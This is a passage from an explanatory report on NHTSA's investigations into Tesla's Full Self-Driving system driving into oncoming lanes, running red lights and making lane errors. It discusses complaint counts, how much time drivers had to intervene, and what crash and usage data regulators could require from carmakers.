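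The second group consisted of 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports about cars on the wrong side of the road. The cars entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road against the traffic. A smaller set of reports described cars that drove straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight. Some reports alleged more than one of these violations, so the counts overlap.

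The cars in these reports went on red or chose the wrong lane. They did not misjudge a gap in traffic, which is the kind of error that makes turns and lane changes notorious, so a rule about gap acceptance would not have covered their errors.

The driver was supposed to prevent all of this by supervising. In some of the reports, the car appeared to move into an oncoming lane with little warning or chance to intervene, so NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough time to react. If they did not, the case for having the driver confirm a lane change before it starts would be stronger, at least in cars where the driver is the only safeguard.

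By December 2025, complaints had risen to 62, and NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for a detailed timeline of every crash and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand because a keyword search for traffic violations had returned so many irrelevant ones, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 February. NHTSA and Tesla had met several times about the case by April, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The investigation does not appear to have led to a recall or moved to a later stage since then.

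In March 2026, NHTSA did advance another investigation of the same system, into how well FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. By then it had counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, far fewer than in the other investigation. NHTSA defined one investigation by what the car did and the other by the conditions it was in, so a left turn into low sun could fall under both.

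Complaints show that a fault exists and sometimes how it happens, but not how common it is, because some drivers complain much more readily than others. Sixty-two complaints could mean a rare fault in a system in constant use, or a frequent fault that few drivers report. Tesla's own safety statistics do not resolve this. Senator Markey's office (2026) called them misleading in a June letter to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation.

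NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its customers drove each month with FSD engaged, which would at least give a rate per mile. But the usage data it requested do not include the number of turns or lane changes. A fixed list of manoeuvres would be useful for counting them, even if it is a poor way to decide when a human must approve one. Regulators could require companies to count every unprotected turn, lane change and construction-zone entry, and to record the light, the weather, the speed limit and how far the vehicle could see. Regulators could then find out which left turns are dangerous before deciding which need approval.
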